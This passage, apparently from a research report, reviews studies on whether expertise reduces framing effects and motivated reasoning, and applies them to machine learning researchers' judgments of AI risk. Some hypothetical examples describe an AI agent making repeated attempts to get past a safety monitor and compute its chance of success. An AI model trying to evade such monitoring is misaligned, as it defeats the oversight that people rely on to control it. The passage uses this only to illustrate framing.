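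Results from problems about European Union policy are similar but much less certain. Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken (2015), in *Choice in politics*, asked 127 students and professionals about lending to a member state, a trade agreement and jobs in an industry facing liberalisation. Each problem offered a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. Of the participants, 59 had at least five years of university study and some work experience, and the researchers compared them with the other 68.

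In the lending problem, 77% of the highly qualified group chose the certain option when the wording was positive and 25% when it was negative, a shift of 52 points, compared with 28 points in the other group. The highly qualified group also shifted more in the trade problem (36 points compared with 4), but less in the employment problem (11 compared with 39). So few people answered each version that differences of this size could easily arise by chance. In the lending problem, for example, the 24-point gap between the groups' shifts has a standard error of about 17 points. In a regression across the whole sample, the frame did not interact significantly with years of study or work.

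The study is also a weak test of professional expertise, because the median age was 25 and only about 6% of participants were public officials. Kuehnhanss and colleagues defend their definition of expertise on the grounds that European institutions recruit officials by education and experience. That makes sense for a question about recruitment, but five years of study and a first job don't make someone an expert on bailouts.

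### Knowing about framing

Philosophers are unusual because many have read about the problems psychologists use to demonstrate bias. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected two comparison groups. They then designed a second experiment to give expertise a better chance of reducing the effect.

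*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects on close copies of the disease problem. One version described a disease expected to kill 800 people, and another described a nuclear meltdown expected to kill 600. On the first problem they saw, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options described deaths and 32% when they described lives saved. Among people with degrees in other subjects, the figures were 83% and 43%.

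The wording moved philosophers by 47 points and the others by 40. This difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.41), but the samples were big enough to make it unlikely that philosophers are much less affected by the wording. If about half of each group saw each version, the 95% confidence interval runs from a shift about 3 points smaller for philosophers than for the others to one about 17 points larger.

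Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked participants what they already knew. Of the philosophers, 62% said they were familiar with framing effects or loss aversion (the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains), and 13% claimed expertise. Neither group showed a smaller framing effect. The result for familiarity is more persuasive because it covers about 300 people. Only about 65 claimed expertise, so the study might have missed even a reduction of 15 or 20 points in that group. Self-reported expertise is also a loose measure of actual expertise.

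Encouraging participants to reflect did not reduce the framing effect either. Half of them had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question, and read instructions to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took longer over the first framing problem, with a median of 77 seconds compared with 45, but the wording affected their answers as much as it affected the other half's. This is a fairly direct test of the idea that experts go wrong in experiments because they answer too quickly. It doesn't show whether a week of thought would reduce the effect, or a discussion with someone who had seen the other version.

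Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that the philosophers read "200 people will be saved" as a minimum, which would justify choosing the sure option in that version. After the first problem, each person saw a second with the opposite wording, and the second answers were less extreme in both versions. If people were reading "200" as "at least 200", the wording should have had the same effect in the second problem. Philosophers should also be quicker than most people to see that the experimenters meant exact numbers.

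The same participants judged versions of the trolley problem, a standard problem in moral philosophy in which sacrificing one person saves five. In the Switch case, a bystander diverts a runaway boxcar onto a track where it kills one person. In the Push case, he pushes someone into its path. People who judged Switch first gave the two cases the same moral rating 24% of the time, while those who judged Push first did so 45% of the time.

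Philosophers showed a slightly smaller order effect than other academics when all the trolley cases were combined, but chance could explain the difference (*p* = 0.08). Professors who specialised in ethics, and so work with such cases professionally, showed no such advantage. Putting Switch second raised their share of equal ratings from 26% to 56%, compared with a rise from 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. This difference was not statistically significant either (*p* = 0.06), and Schwitzgebel and Cushman made many such comparisons, so it is not good evidence that ethicists are *more* susceptible. A later Daily Nous post, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, reports that other researchers have since confirmed the order effects.

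Schwitzgebel and Cushman say the result surprised them. They were still inclined to think that order or wording would not much sway a philosopher with enough expertise and a settled view. Their sample can't rule that out for a handful of leading specialists, but it does show that it is unwise to assume people resist framing just because they can explain it.

### Tennis shots and ski slopes

Of these groups, expert tennis players show the largest apparent reduction in framing effects. *The impact of framing effects, competitive state, and time pressure on risk-taking* (Shangguan and Zha, 2025) reports two experiments, each with 40 experts, 40 intermediate players and 40 novices. The experts held China's National Level 1 ranking, and the novices were unranked university tennis students. Participants read descriptions of match situations, some worded in terms of gains and others in terms of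 losses, and chose between a cautious and a risky shot.

In the first experiment, wording about losses raised novices' risky choices from 30% to 66% when they were leading and from 7% to 84% when they were trailing. For experts, the changes were only from 7% to 13% and from 72% to 81%. Experts mostly played safe when ahead and took risks when behind, whatever the wording. Their shifts were also smaller in log-odds, so the difference isn't just a result of their starting near 0% or 100%.

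The second experiment, with new players, gave similar results. Without time pressure, the wording moved experts by 2 points when they were leading and 4 when they were trailing, compared with 62 and 46 for novices. Being older can't explain the experts' resistance, because they were younger than the novices, averaging 17 or 18.

However, the paper contains errors that make its numbers hard to trust. The text states that novices who were leading and read positive wording took significantly fewer risks than experts, but the averages are 30% for novices and 7% for experts. The standard deviations in the first experiment are also too small. If each player made five choices in each condition, individual scores could only be multiples of 20%, and a group averaging 30% would have a standard deviation of at least 10 points. Shangguan and Zha give 3.15. They may have mislabeled standard errors as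 standard deviations, in which case the main finding could still hold, but it needs independent replication before it counts as strong evidence.

Practice in a field doesn't always bring this kind of stability. *Should I Judge Safety or Danger?* (Stephensen, Schulze and colleagues, 2021) reports six studies with 1,599 recreational backcountry skiers at avalanche safety seminars in Norway. In the studies that recorded experience, participants averaged about 8 to 12 years of skiing in avalanche terrain. The skiers saw photographs of slopes with information about steepness and avalanche conditions. Half rated how safe each slope was on a seven-point scale, and half rated how dangerous it was.

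The researchers reversed the danger ratings to compare the two groups. In the first four studies, where the evidence about each slope was ambiguous, skiers asked how dangerous a slope was had 1.6 to 2.0 times the odds of giving a higher safety rating, compared with skiers asked how safe it was. The researchers had first expected the word "safe" to make people feel safer. Stephensen and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence of whichever quality they are asked to rate, and that on an ambiguous slope they don't find enough of it to give a high rating.

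Two further studies included slopes that avalanche experts had classed as clearly safe or clearly dangerous. The question affected ratings of the dangerous slopes in both studies, so clear evidence of danger did not remove the effect. It affected ratings of the safe slopes in only one study.

The wording affected what skiers said they would do much less. In the first and largest study, 42% of those who rated safety said they would ski the slope, compared with 45% of those who rated danger. Part of the effect may therefore come from how people use the two scales. Someone who avoids the top of any scale will look cautious when she rates safety and relaxed when she rates danger, even if she sees the slope the same way both times. This matters for AI risk because surveys often ask people to rate an uncertain hazard without also asking what they would do about it.

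The skiers were amateurs, and the experiments had no novice group. A technical failure left some of the data on experience missing, so the researchers did not analyse whether framing affected more experienced skiers less than the others. The results are evidence that years of practice don't make people immune to framing, but the experiments didn't test whether practice reduces the effect.

### How the groups compare

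Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis as finding no significant difference between types of participant, whereas Kuehnhanss and colleagues cite it as suggesting that experts may be less susceptible to framing than students. Both could be right if framing affected experts somewhat less on average but the difference was not statistically significant.

None of the experiments in this section has separate results for natural scientists, engineers or computer scientists. The nearest group is the 921 academics from outside philosophy, whose choices moved by 40 points. Anyone who applies these findings to machine learning researchers must assume that they respond like accountants or philosophers, which is plausible for equivalence framing but untested here.

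The last column of the table compares the size of the framing effect in the more expert group with its size in the comparison group.

| Profession or group | Task | In their field? | Comparison group | Effect among the more expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior experimental economists (75) | Registering for a conference with a "discount" or "penalty" | A familiar task, but not a research question | Junior researchers (45) | Smaller, but from a fragile result |
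| Intelligence agents (36) | 30 choices between options described as gains or losses | Only loosely, since risky decisions are part of the job | Students and other adults | Larger |
| Accountants (259) | Disease problem | No | Students (648) | About the same |
| Accountants (259) | Business problems | Yes | Students (648) | About the same |
| Philosophers (497) | Lives saved or lost in a disease outbreak or nuclear accident | Many knew about framing effects | Other academics (921) | About the same |
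| Philosophers (497) | Trolley cases in different orders | Yes, especially for ethicists | Other academics (921) | About the same |
| Highly qualified students and professionals (59) | European Union policy problems | For some | Less qualified participants (68) | Unclear, with mixed directions |
| Expert tennis players (40 in each experiment) | Cautious or risky shots | Yes | Players at two lower skill levels | Much smaller than among novices, but the paper has errors |
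| Recreational backcountry skiers (1,599) | Rating how "safe" or "dangerous" a slope is | Yes, as amateurs | None | Effect present, but no comparison possible |

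## Why would expertise help in some cases and not in others?

The results so far look less contradictory if expertise protects against framing in several different ways. A senior economist, an accountant and a tennis player have different kinds of expertise, and each kind might weaken one framing effect but not another. Five explanations have some evidence: skill with numbers, noticing that two versions of a question are equivalent, practice with feedback, reliance on the gist of a problem, and settled opinions. They lead to different predictions about how framing affects a machine learning researcher's judgments of AI risk.

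### Skill with numbers

Numerate people convert easily between equivalence frames, so they may judge with both figures in mind. Jarrett (2006), in *Reasons to do your maths homework*, describes a test of this idea by Ellen Peters and colleagues, who had 100 students rate another student's exam performance on a seven-point scale. Less numerate students tended to rate her higher when told she had answered 74% of the questions correctly than when told she had answered 26% incorrectly. The wording had less effect on the more numerate students.

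The comparison is only a correlation, and students who are good with numbers may also read more carefully. Numeracy also didn't protect the accountants from framing effects in the disease and business problems. One likely reason is that people can judge an exam score by converting it, but they can't use arithmetic to choose between the options in the disease problem because both save the same number of people on average.

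Skill with numbers can even add a bias. Reyna and colleagues describe earlier experiments on two bets that both offer a 7-in-36 chance of winning $9. A player who doesn't win gets nothing in one bet and loses 5 cents in the other. The bet with the loss is never better and usually worse, but people rated it more attractive, and the gap was larger among the more numerate. Peters and colleagues argue that numerate people draw more feeling from comparing numbers, and $9 seems like a lot next to 5 cents.

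If numeracy is what matters, a machine learning researcher should respond almost identically to "catches 95%" and "misses 5%", because she can easily convert one into the other. Numeracy would give her no advantage over a non-expert when reading an article that dwells on loss of control instead of new medicines, because that framing doesn't depend on a figure she can convert.

### Seeing both versions

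Perhaps people with high cognitive ability are as susceptible as anyone else when they see only one framing, but quicker to spot an inconsistency when they see both. Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, found across seven studies that many biases, including framing effects, were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, an article from the same research group, specifies that susceptibility to framing is largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version.

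The number of versions matters because a reader who sees two can compare them. Someone who reads that one programme leaves 200 survivors, and then that another leaves 400 dead, can subtract from 600, see that the programmes are the same, and make her second answer consistent with her first. She can't do this if she reads only about survivors, because she gives only one answer.

Even seeing both wordings may not reduce framing effects. In the study by Reyna and colleagues, accountants and students saw both wordings, but in problems about different topics, and framing effects were no smaller overall on the second problem than on the first. The change of topic probably hid the match between the problems, so participants had no reason to reconsider.

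Stanovich and West's result concerns intelligence, not expertise, and the article on intelligence tests draws on university samples. Students differ less in ability than the general public does, so a broader sample might show a stronger link. Still, the result suggests how a survey could mislead. Suppose it asks everyone for both the chance that AI causes human extinction and the chance that humanity survives AI. Machine learning researchers will probably give answers that add up to 100% more often than lay people do. That wouldn't show that framing affects researchers less when a journalist asks only one of the questions, as usually happens.

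### Practice and feedback

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agree on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to predict, and the expert must have had a chance to learn its regularities. They argue that it matters how soon experts find out whether they were right. A tennis player learns within seconds whether a risky shot was a mistake, while most professionals wait much longer and some never find out. The two had expected to disagree, since Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment and Klein had studied how people such as fire commanders decide well without comparing options.

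Chess meets both conditions. Masters recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to acquire. Some nurses in newborn intensive care units could likewise tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. By contrast, when Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt that he understood each candidate.

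Formal training doesn't seem to replace this kind of practice. Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked statisticians and methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would use in various experiments. When they followed their intuition, they chose badly and failed to apply rules they knew. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that experience has to provide immediate and accurate feedback, and that feedback can be accurate only if the task is predictable.

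All of this concerns whether intuitions are accurate, and an expert with accurate intuitions could still respond to wording. It is an inference that a person who recognises a situation needs to rely less on how someone describes it. The tennis results fit this inference, if they hold up. The results for backcountry skiers also fit, because a skier who misjudges a dangerous slope usually gets down safely and may conclude that she judged it well.

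Machine learning researchers get quick feedback on some judgments, such as whether a change to a model improves its test scores. They have had none on their estimates of human extinction, and nobody would survive to learn from an event that proved the low estimates wrong. Feedback should therefore make researchers more resistant to framing than lay people on everyday technical questions, but not on extreme risks. Whether a monitor would catch a model trying to evade it falls in between, because a laboratory can stage such attempts and count how many are caught, which gives researchers practice at judging part of the risk.

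### The gist of the problem

Fuzzy-trace theory, which Reyna and colleagues used to explain the accountants' choices, leads to a less flattering prediction. According to the theory, people store a problem in several forms at once. The verbatim form keeps the exact numbers, another keeps only which quantities are larger or smaller, and the simplest, the categorical gist, reduces each quantity to some or none.

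In the disease problem, the exact numbers favour neither option. Comparing larger and smaller quantities doesn't settle the choice either, because the gamble offers a better outcome with a lower probability. That leaves the reader with the categorical gist, the difference between some and none. When the options describe survivors, the choice is between saving some people and possibly saving none, which favours the sure option. When they describe deaths, the choice is between some people dying and possibly nobody dying, which favours the gamble. The reader can therefore understand every number and still have a preference that depends on the wording.

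The best evidence for this is that people often become indifferent between the options when the description of the gamble omits the two-thirds chance that nobody is saved. A theory based on calculation has trouble explaining why the omission matters, because readers can easily work out the missing part and an outcome of zero adds nothing to the average.

Reyna and colleagues also gave their participants the Allais paradox, where the arithmetic does favour one option. In the standard version, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, which are the same two options with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each. Because the change is the same for both options, anyone who prefers the safer one in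 the first choice should also prefer it in the second. The riskier option is worth $390,000 more on average in both choices.

Yet the share choosing the riskier option rose from 54% in the first choice to 90% in the second among students, and from 55% to 85% among accountants. According to fuzzy-trace theory, the certain million appeals to people in the first choice because the gamble might pay nothing, but in the second choice both options might pay nothing, so people go for the larger prize.

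Reyna (2018), in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, argues that people rely more on gist as they gain experience in a domain, so certain biases grow with knowledge. The evidence that biases grow is weaker than the evidence that people rely on gist. Only the small group of intelligence agents clearly showed larger framing effects than students. The accountants did not, and their shift on the Allais problems was, if anything, slightly smaller than the students'. Those results show that expertise didn't help, but they are also what we would expect if expertise had no effect on framing.

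On this theory, a machine learning researcher should respond at least as strongly as a lay person to wording that changes a risk from "some" to "none". She might strongly prefer a safety measure that "eliminates" one route to catastrophe over one that halves the total risk, even if the second would prevent more expected harm. But her gist could also come from technical knowledge. Suppose an agent makes 20 independent attempts to get past a monitor that catches 95% of them. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A researcher who sees this immediately may remember the monitor as "will fail" whether it is described as catching 95% of attempts or missing 5%, and relying on gist would then protect her from the framing effect.

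### Information in the choice of words

Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that responding to an equivalence frame is often not a mistake, because a speaker's choice between two equivalent descriptions can carry information. They call frames information equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant to her decision from the speaker's choice between them. They argue that a framing effect has the implications for rationality that psychologists usually draw from it only when the frames are information equivalent.

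In one earlier experiment, people described a cup with liquid up to the halfway mark. They were more likely to call it "half empty" if it had started full. Listeners who heard "half empty" were also more likely to infer that the cup had started full. "Half empty" and "half full" are logically equivalent, but listeners learned something true from the speaker's choice between them.

In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (2017), Leong, McKenzie and colleagues tested whether inferences like this are enough to produce a framing effect. They asked students to imagine recruiting a high-school basketball player, described as having either made 40% of his shots or missed 60%. Students who rated his value from 0 to 10 gave him an average of 4.9 in the "made" version and 3.4 in the "missed" version.

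Other students read the same descriptions but guessed how often a typical player scores. Their guesses averaged 42% after "made" and 49% after "missed", as though "missed" suggested that the recruit was below average. The researchers then passed each guess to a new student as background information, and gave all the new students the same description of the recruit, which stated both what he had made and what he had missed. These students rated him 5.5 if the guess they received came from someone who had seen "made" and 4.5 if it came from someone who had seen "missed".

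The inferences alone therefore produced a gap about two-thirds as large as the ordinary one, though the samples were too small to estimate that share precisely. The experiment shows that inference can cause a framing effect, but not that it causes most of the effect when nobody asks readers to think about what is typical.

If framing effects often come from inferring what a sentence implies, people who are good at such inferences should show larger effects. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, tested this with a report that girls and boys are equally good at maths. When the report said that girls do as well as boys, which makes boys the standard of comparison, more readers judged boys to be naturally better. In the first experiment, with 597 adults, those who chose the group used as the standard scored 80% on a separate test of drawing such implications,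 compared with 70% for those who did not. Tests of reflective thinking did not predict whose judgments followed the frame.

The wording had less effect on readers who named the crucial sentence as an influence on their answer. Among them, 51% chose boys in one version and 29% in the other, compared with 77% and 35% among the rest. A second experiment included groups without a stereotype, such as people from Montana and Wyoming. For those groups, noticing the sentence did not reduce its effect. It seems that people reject an implication when they have a reason to distrust it, and that understanding the wording doesn't give them such a reason.

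Reyna and colleagues object to the information argument on the grounds that people who interpret the versions as equivalent still show framing effects. This is a good objection for choices between a sure outcome and a gamble, which is what they studied, but it is weaker against the basketball experiment, in which people rated a single thing.

Suppose a company says its monitor "misses 5%" of escape attempts. A lay reader may reasonably infer that other monitors miss fewer. A researcher who already knows the usual rate can ignore the hint, so she may respond less to the wording because she has less to learn from it. But researchers could infer more than outsiders from some word choices, since they know which colleagues prefer which terms and why. In an experiment, though, experimenters assign the wording at random, so such inferences will be wrong even when the habit of making them is sensible.

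### Settled opinions

Knowledge of a subject should matter most for judgments about that subject. Leong and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, which measured people's knowledge of basketball and showed them framed descriptions of both basketball and medical treatments. The wording had less effect on basketball experts' judgments about basketball, which the researchers attribute to a firmer idea of how often players score. Their first experiment found no significant link between the framing effect and knowledge of the game. But that experiment relied on students' own descriptions of their knowledge, and only 9% of the 414 students called themselves very knowledgeable.

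Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much anyone should move. When the uncertainty around both the prior opinion and the message follows a bell curve, the rule is:

shift = [prior variance / (prior variance + message variance)] × (message − prior mean)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lay reader and an expert both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, then read an article that implies 30%. The standard deviation measures how uncertain each figure is, and the variance is its square. The article's figure has a standard deviation of 20 points. The lay reader is unsure of her own figure, so hers is also 20. The expert has thought about the subject for years, and hers is 5.

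- Lay reader: [400 / (400 + 400)] × (30 − 10) = 10 points
- Expert: [25 / (25 + 400)] × (30 − 10) = about 1.2 points

(Bell curves only roughly fit probabilities this close to zero, so a careful analysis would use log-odds.) The lay reader moves more than eight times as far, but both readers have weighted the article correctly given their own uncertainty.

Now suppose that vivid writing makes both readers overrate the article, so that they treat its standard deviation as 10 instead of 20. The lay reader moves 16 points and the expert moves 4, although both misjudged the article equally. The expert's shift is over three times what the rule recommends, compared with 1.6 times for the lay reader, so a smaller shift doesn't necessarily mean less bias.

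The same problem arises when an experiment compares two frames. If random assignment gives both groups the same average prior, that prior cancels out. The framing effect then equals the fraction in square brackets multiplied by the gap between the messages readers take from the two frames. A small effect could mean that experts took nearly the same message from both, which would be real resistance to wording. It could also mean they took very different messages and gave both little weight. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to ask people how certain they were beforehand and what they thought each frame implied.

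The expert's certainty may be unjustified. If the evidence supports a standard deviation of 20, she should have moved her estimate 10 points, as the lay reader did. Without feedback on catastrophes, years of thinking about them could make her more certain but no more accurate. A firm opinion may also come from loyalty to a group.

Studies of political knowledge show why researchers should measure opinion and understanding separately. Some experiments found larger framing effects among people who knew less about politics, while others found larger effects among those who knew more. Druckman and Kjersten Nelson argued in 2003 that these findings conflict because researchers had not accounted for prior opinions. Knowledgeable people tend to have firmer views, which a frame is less likely to change. But they also understand more easily why the consideration a frame stresses matters, so among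 people whose views are equally firm, the more knowledgeable may respond more.

An article that stresses the arguments about loss of control might sway an engineer who has never encountered them more than it sways a lay reader who finds them hard to follow. The engineer has the technical background to understand the arguments and no existing opinion to limit their effect.

### Predictions for AI researchers

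The table compares a machine learning researcher with a lay person. "Smaller" means that the frame should have less effect on the researcher.

| Explanation | Equivalence frames ("catches 95%" or "misses 5%") | Emphasis frames (loss of control or new medicines) | Where the predictions conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with numbers | Smaller | No difference | With gist on equivalence frames; with settled opinions on emphasis frames |
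| Seeing both versions | Smaller only if she sees both and recognises the match | No difference, because the versions differ in content | With skill with numbers, if she sees only one version |
| Practice and feedback | Smaller for questions that she can test, such as a monitor's performance | No difference for unprecedented catastrophes | With settled opinions on catastrophes |
| Gist | As large or larger, unless technical knowledge gives both wordings the same gist | As large or larger if the emphasis changes the gist | With skill with numbers on equivalence frames; with settled opinions on both types |
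| Settled opinions | Smaller if she knows the usual rate | Smaller if her view is firm; possibly larger if she has technical skill but no firm view | With feedback on catastrophes; with gist on both types |

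## Does expertise make motivated reasoning stronger?

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favors a conclusion one has reason to want. Some psychologists think skill makes it worse, because people who are good with evidence are also good at finding support for what they want to believe. The best-known experiment behind this idea has not held up well in later tests, although many of those tests did find motivated reasoning. In the clearest result on professionals, judges and lawyers set their values aside when interpreting statutes but not when judging the risk of climate change. How much training protects machine learning researchers may therefore depend on whether AI risk falls within their expertise.

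### How one frame can divide experts

An ordinary frame shifts most readers in the same direction. People are more likely to choose the sure option when they read about lives saved, whatever group they belong to. Motivated reasoning pushes people apart, because different people want different conclusions. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group at Yale Law School, traces the idea to a study by Hastorf and Cantril, who showed students from two colleges a film of a football game between their schools. The students tended to see a penalty call as correct if it helped their own team and mistaken if it hurt it.

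Cultural cognition is the thesis that people fit their beliefs about risk to the values of the groups they belong to. In one experiment on this thesis, 200 American adults watched a video of a protest that the police had broken up. The researchers told half of them that the protesters opposed abortion and were outside a clinic, and the other half that the protesters were students outside a military recruitment centre, objecting to the ban on openly gay people in the armed forces. Viewers with opposing values who thought they were watching the same protest disagreed about whether the protesters had blocked and threatened people, as did viewers with the same values who thought they were watching different protests.

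A label like this resembles an emphasis frame, since the two versions differ in content. Its effects on different groups can cancel out. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, asked members of the public to rule on whether a group had broken a law against depositing junk or debris by leaving 400 large water containers in a desert wildlife preserve. In one version, aid workers had left the water for people crossing the border illegally. In the other, construction workers had left it to drink while building a border fence.

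The researchers sorted people by two kinds of values: whether authority should follow settled social roles (hierarchical) or not (egalitarian), and whether people should look after themselves (individualist) or each other (communitarian). The table shows how many found that the group had broken the law.

| Values | Aid workers | Fence builders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical and individualist | 77% | 41% | +36 points |
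| Egalitarian and communitarian | 52% | 74% | −22 points |

If *w* is the first group's share of a sample that contains only these two groups, the average effect is

F = *w* × 36 + (1 − *w*) × (−22)

If the two groups are the same size, the average effect is 7 points. If the first group makes up 38% of the sample, the average is zero, and a researcher who looked only at that average would conclude that the defendants' identity made no difference, even though it changed the verdicts of both groups by more than 20 points.

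The same could happen with AI researchers. In an invented example, an experimenter describes a worrying test result and attributes it either to campaigners for a pause in AI development or to an AI company. Researchers who already fear loss of control rate the result 12 points more serious when it comes from the campaigners, and sceptics rate it 12 points less serious. If the two groups are the same size, the average effect is zero, which looks like the immunity defined in the first section. To detect the effect, the experimenter has to record researchers' views beforehand and analyse each group separately.

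Cancellation is not a concern in the earlier studies of doctors and accountants, because the participants had little reason to take sides over an unnamed drug or an invented disease, and wording clearly shifted their averages.

### Climate change and science literacy

In *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) found that cultural values divided members of the public over climate change most sharply among those with the most science literacy and technical reasoning ability. This group was also not the most concerned about the climate. These findings conflict with the popular explanation that people disagree about risks because they don't understand the science. If that were right, people who understood it better should disagree less.

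The researchers argue that this happens because individuals and society have different interests. One person's opinion about the climate has almost no effect on the climate, but she could lose her friends' trust or even her job if her social circle rejects that opinion. Someone who is good at science has the same incentive as anyone else to agree with her group, and she can find better arguments for the group's view.

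This evidence is correlational, so other explanations could also fit it. People who know more science may also follow politics more closely, or have read more of their own side's arguments. To test whether skill itself divides people, researchers needed to give everyone the same problem and vary only whether the correct answer suited their politics.

### A skin cream and a gun ban

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) ran that experiment with 1,111 American adults and reported it in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. Each person read a description of a study and a table of its results. In one version, the study tested a new cream for skin rashes. The counts below also appear in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*.

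| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Most people look at the top row, see that about three times as many patients improved as got worse, and conclude that the cream works. But this ignores how patients did without it. Another common shortcut is to compare the 223 who improved with the cream to the 107 who improved without it, which ignores the fact that far more patients used the cream. The correct method is to compare rates:

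- With the cream: 223 / (223 + 75) = about 75% improved
- Without the cream: 107 / (107 + 21) = about 84% improved

So patients who used the cream were less likely to get better. Kahan and colleagues chose the counts so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. In a second version, they swapped the column headings, so the cream helped but both shortcuts pointed to harm.

Two further versions used the same design for a political question. The rows were cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns and cities that had not, and the columns showed whether crime had gone up or down. The correct reading was that the ban reduced crime in one version and increased it in the other.

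Overall, 59% of people got the problem wrong. On the skin-cream versions, even the more numerate half of the sample was right only 48% of the time. Accuracy reached 75% only among roughly the top tenth, who had answered at least seven numeracy questions correctly. On the gun-ban versions, the same top group was right only 57% of the time.

Politics accounted for much of that drop. More numerate people did considerably better on the gun-ban problem when the correct answer suited their politics, but little better when it didn't. Partisans with seven correct numeracy answers were 45 percentage points more likely to solve the problem when the correct answer suited their politics than when it didn't, compared with 25 points for those with three correct answers. On the skin-cream problem, politics made no meaningful difference at either level of numeracy.

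The gap was 20 points larger among more numerate people, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 36 points. The original data were therefore compatible with numeracy making politics matter much more or only slightly more.

Kahan and colleagues suggest that people check the numbers when the quick answer is unwelcome and stop when it is welcome. A simple model shows why this would make the gap grow with skill. Let *s* be the chance that someone who checks finds the correct answer, and suppose that nobody who relies on a shortcut does. Let *u* and *v* be the chances that she checks after an unwelcome and a welcome quick answer. Then

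gap = *s* × (*u* − *v*)

Suppose everyone checks 80% of the time after an unwelcome quick answer and 30% of the time after a welcome one. A person with *s* = 50% then has a gap of 25 points, and a person with *s* = 90% has a gap of 45. These values are invented to match the two gaps in the experiment. The more skilled person has a larger gap because she succeeds more often when she checks, not because she has a stronger wish to reach one conclusion.

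In this model, the more skilled person is also more accurate than the less skilled person, at 72% versus 40% when the correct answer suits them and 27% versus 15% when it doesn't. A wider gap between skilled partisans therefore doesn't have to mean their judgments are less reliable than other people's.

### Later tests of motivated numeracy

Researchers have repeated this experiment many times, mostly without clear success. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent success, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results.

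Some results are hard to classify. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered replication. Stagnaro and colleagues count its result as mixed, while *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists it among studies that did not find the effect. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration policy. They reported reproducing the effect but found no greater polarisation among highly numerate people, and Stagnaro and colleagues count the study as a failed replication.

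These disagreements arise partly because "motivated numeracy" combines two claims. One is that people interpret data more accurately when the correct answer suits them. The other is that this bias is larger in people who are good with numbers. Only the second implies that skill makes motivated reasoning stronger.

Kahan and Ellen Peters, two of the original researchers, argued that the early failed replications relied on small samples of easily recruited volunteers, which can't show how typical Americans reason. In 2017, the Cultural Cognition Project published a guest post that also questioned whether one of the first of these studies, by Ballarini and Sloman, was a convincing replication.

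Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to address this objection. They preregistered it, recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, and confirmed with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. They kept the original counts but spread them across five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

People showed a political bias, as they were 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. But numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them (*p* = 0.94 for the difference). On gun control, the topic of the original experiment, the pattern was if anything reversed. The bias was 19 points in the less numerate half of the sample and 2 points in the more numerate half, although the change with numeracy wasn't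 statistically significant (*p* = 0.089). Only taxes gave a pattern like the original one, and that wasn't significant either (*p* = 0.069).

This is stronger evidence than the original experiment because the sample was twice as large and the study covered more topics. Numeracy is therefore unlikely to generally strengthen political bias by much. Across the five topics, more numerate participants were about as biased as everyone else, so the study doesn't show that numeracy removes the bias.

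The bias also does not appear on every political topic. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people similar problems about topics such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns. Democrats and Republicans were about equally accurate on all of them.

### The same pattern without a motive

People could also give different answers because they start with different beliefs. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2022) make this argument in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*. As Stagnaro and colleagues summarise it, people who reason well may rely more on their existing beliefs about a topic, which could produce the original pattern even if they had no wish to protect their group.

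Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman is 80% sure that gun bans reduce crime. She knows that she interprets tables like this correctly only 60% of the time, and she assumes that the study found the truth. Her first impression is that the table shows crime going up. By Bayes' rule, the chance that her impression is right is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = about 27%

She should conclude that she probably misread the table and answer that crime went down. A man who is 80% sure that bans increase crime and has the same first impression, that crime went up, should be 86% confident in it. They give opposite answers to the same problem, even though both used the same rule and neither was trying to protect a belief.

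Prior beliefs explain why people disagree, but not why skilled people would disagree more. If the woman interpreted tables correctly 90% of the time, the same calculation would make her 69% confident in her impression, and she would give the same answer as the man. For the gap to grow with skill, skilled people would have to hold firmer prior beliefs or give them more weight. That may well be true of experts, since the basketball experiment in the previous section suggested that knowledge can make views firmer.

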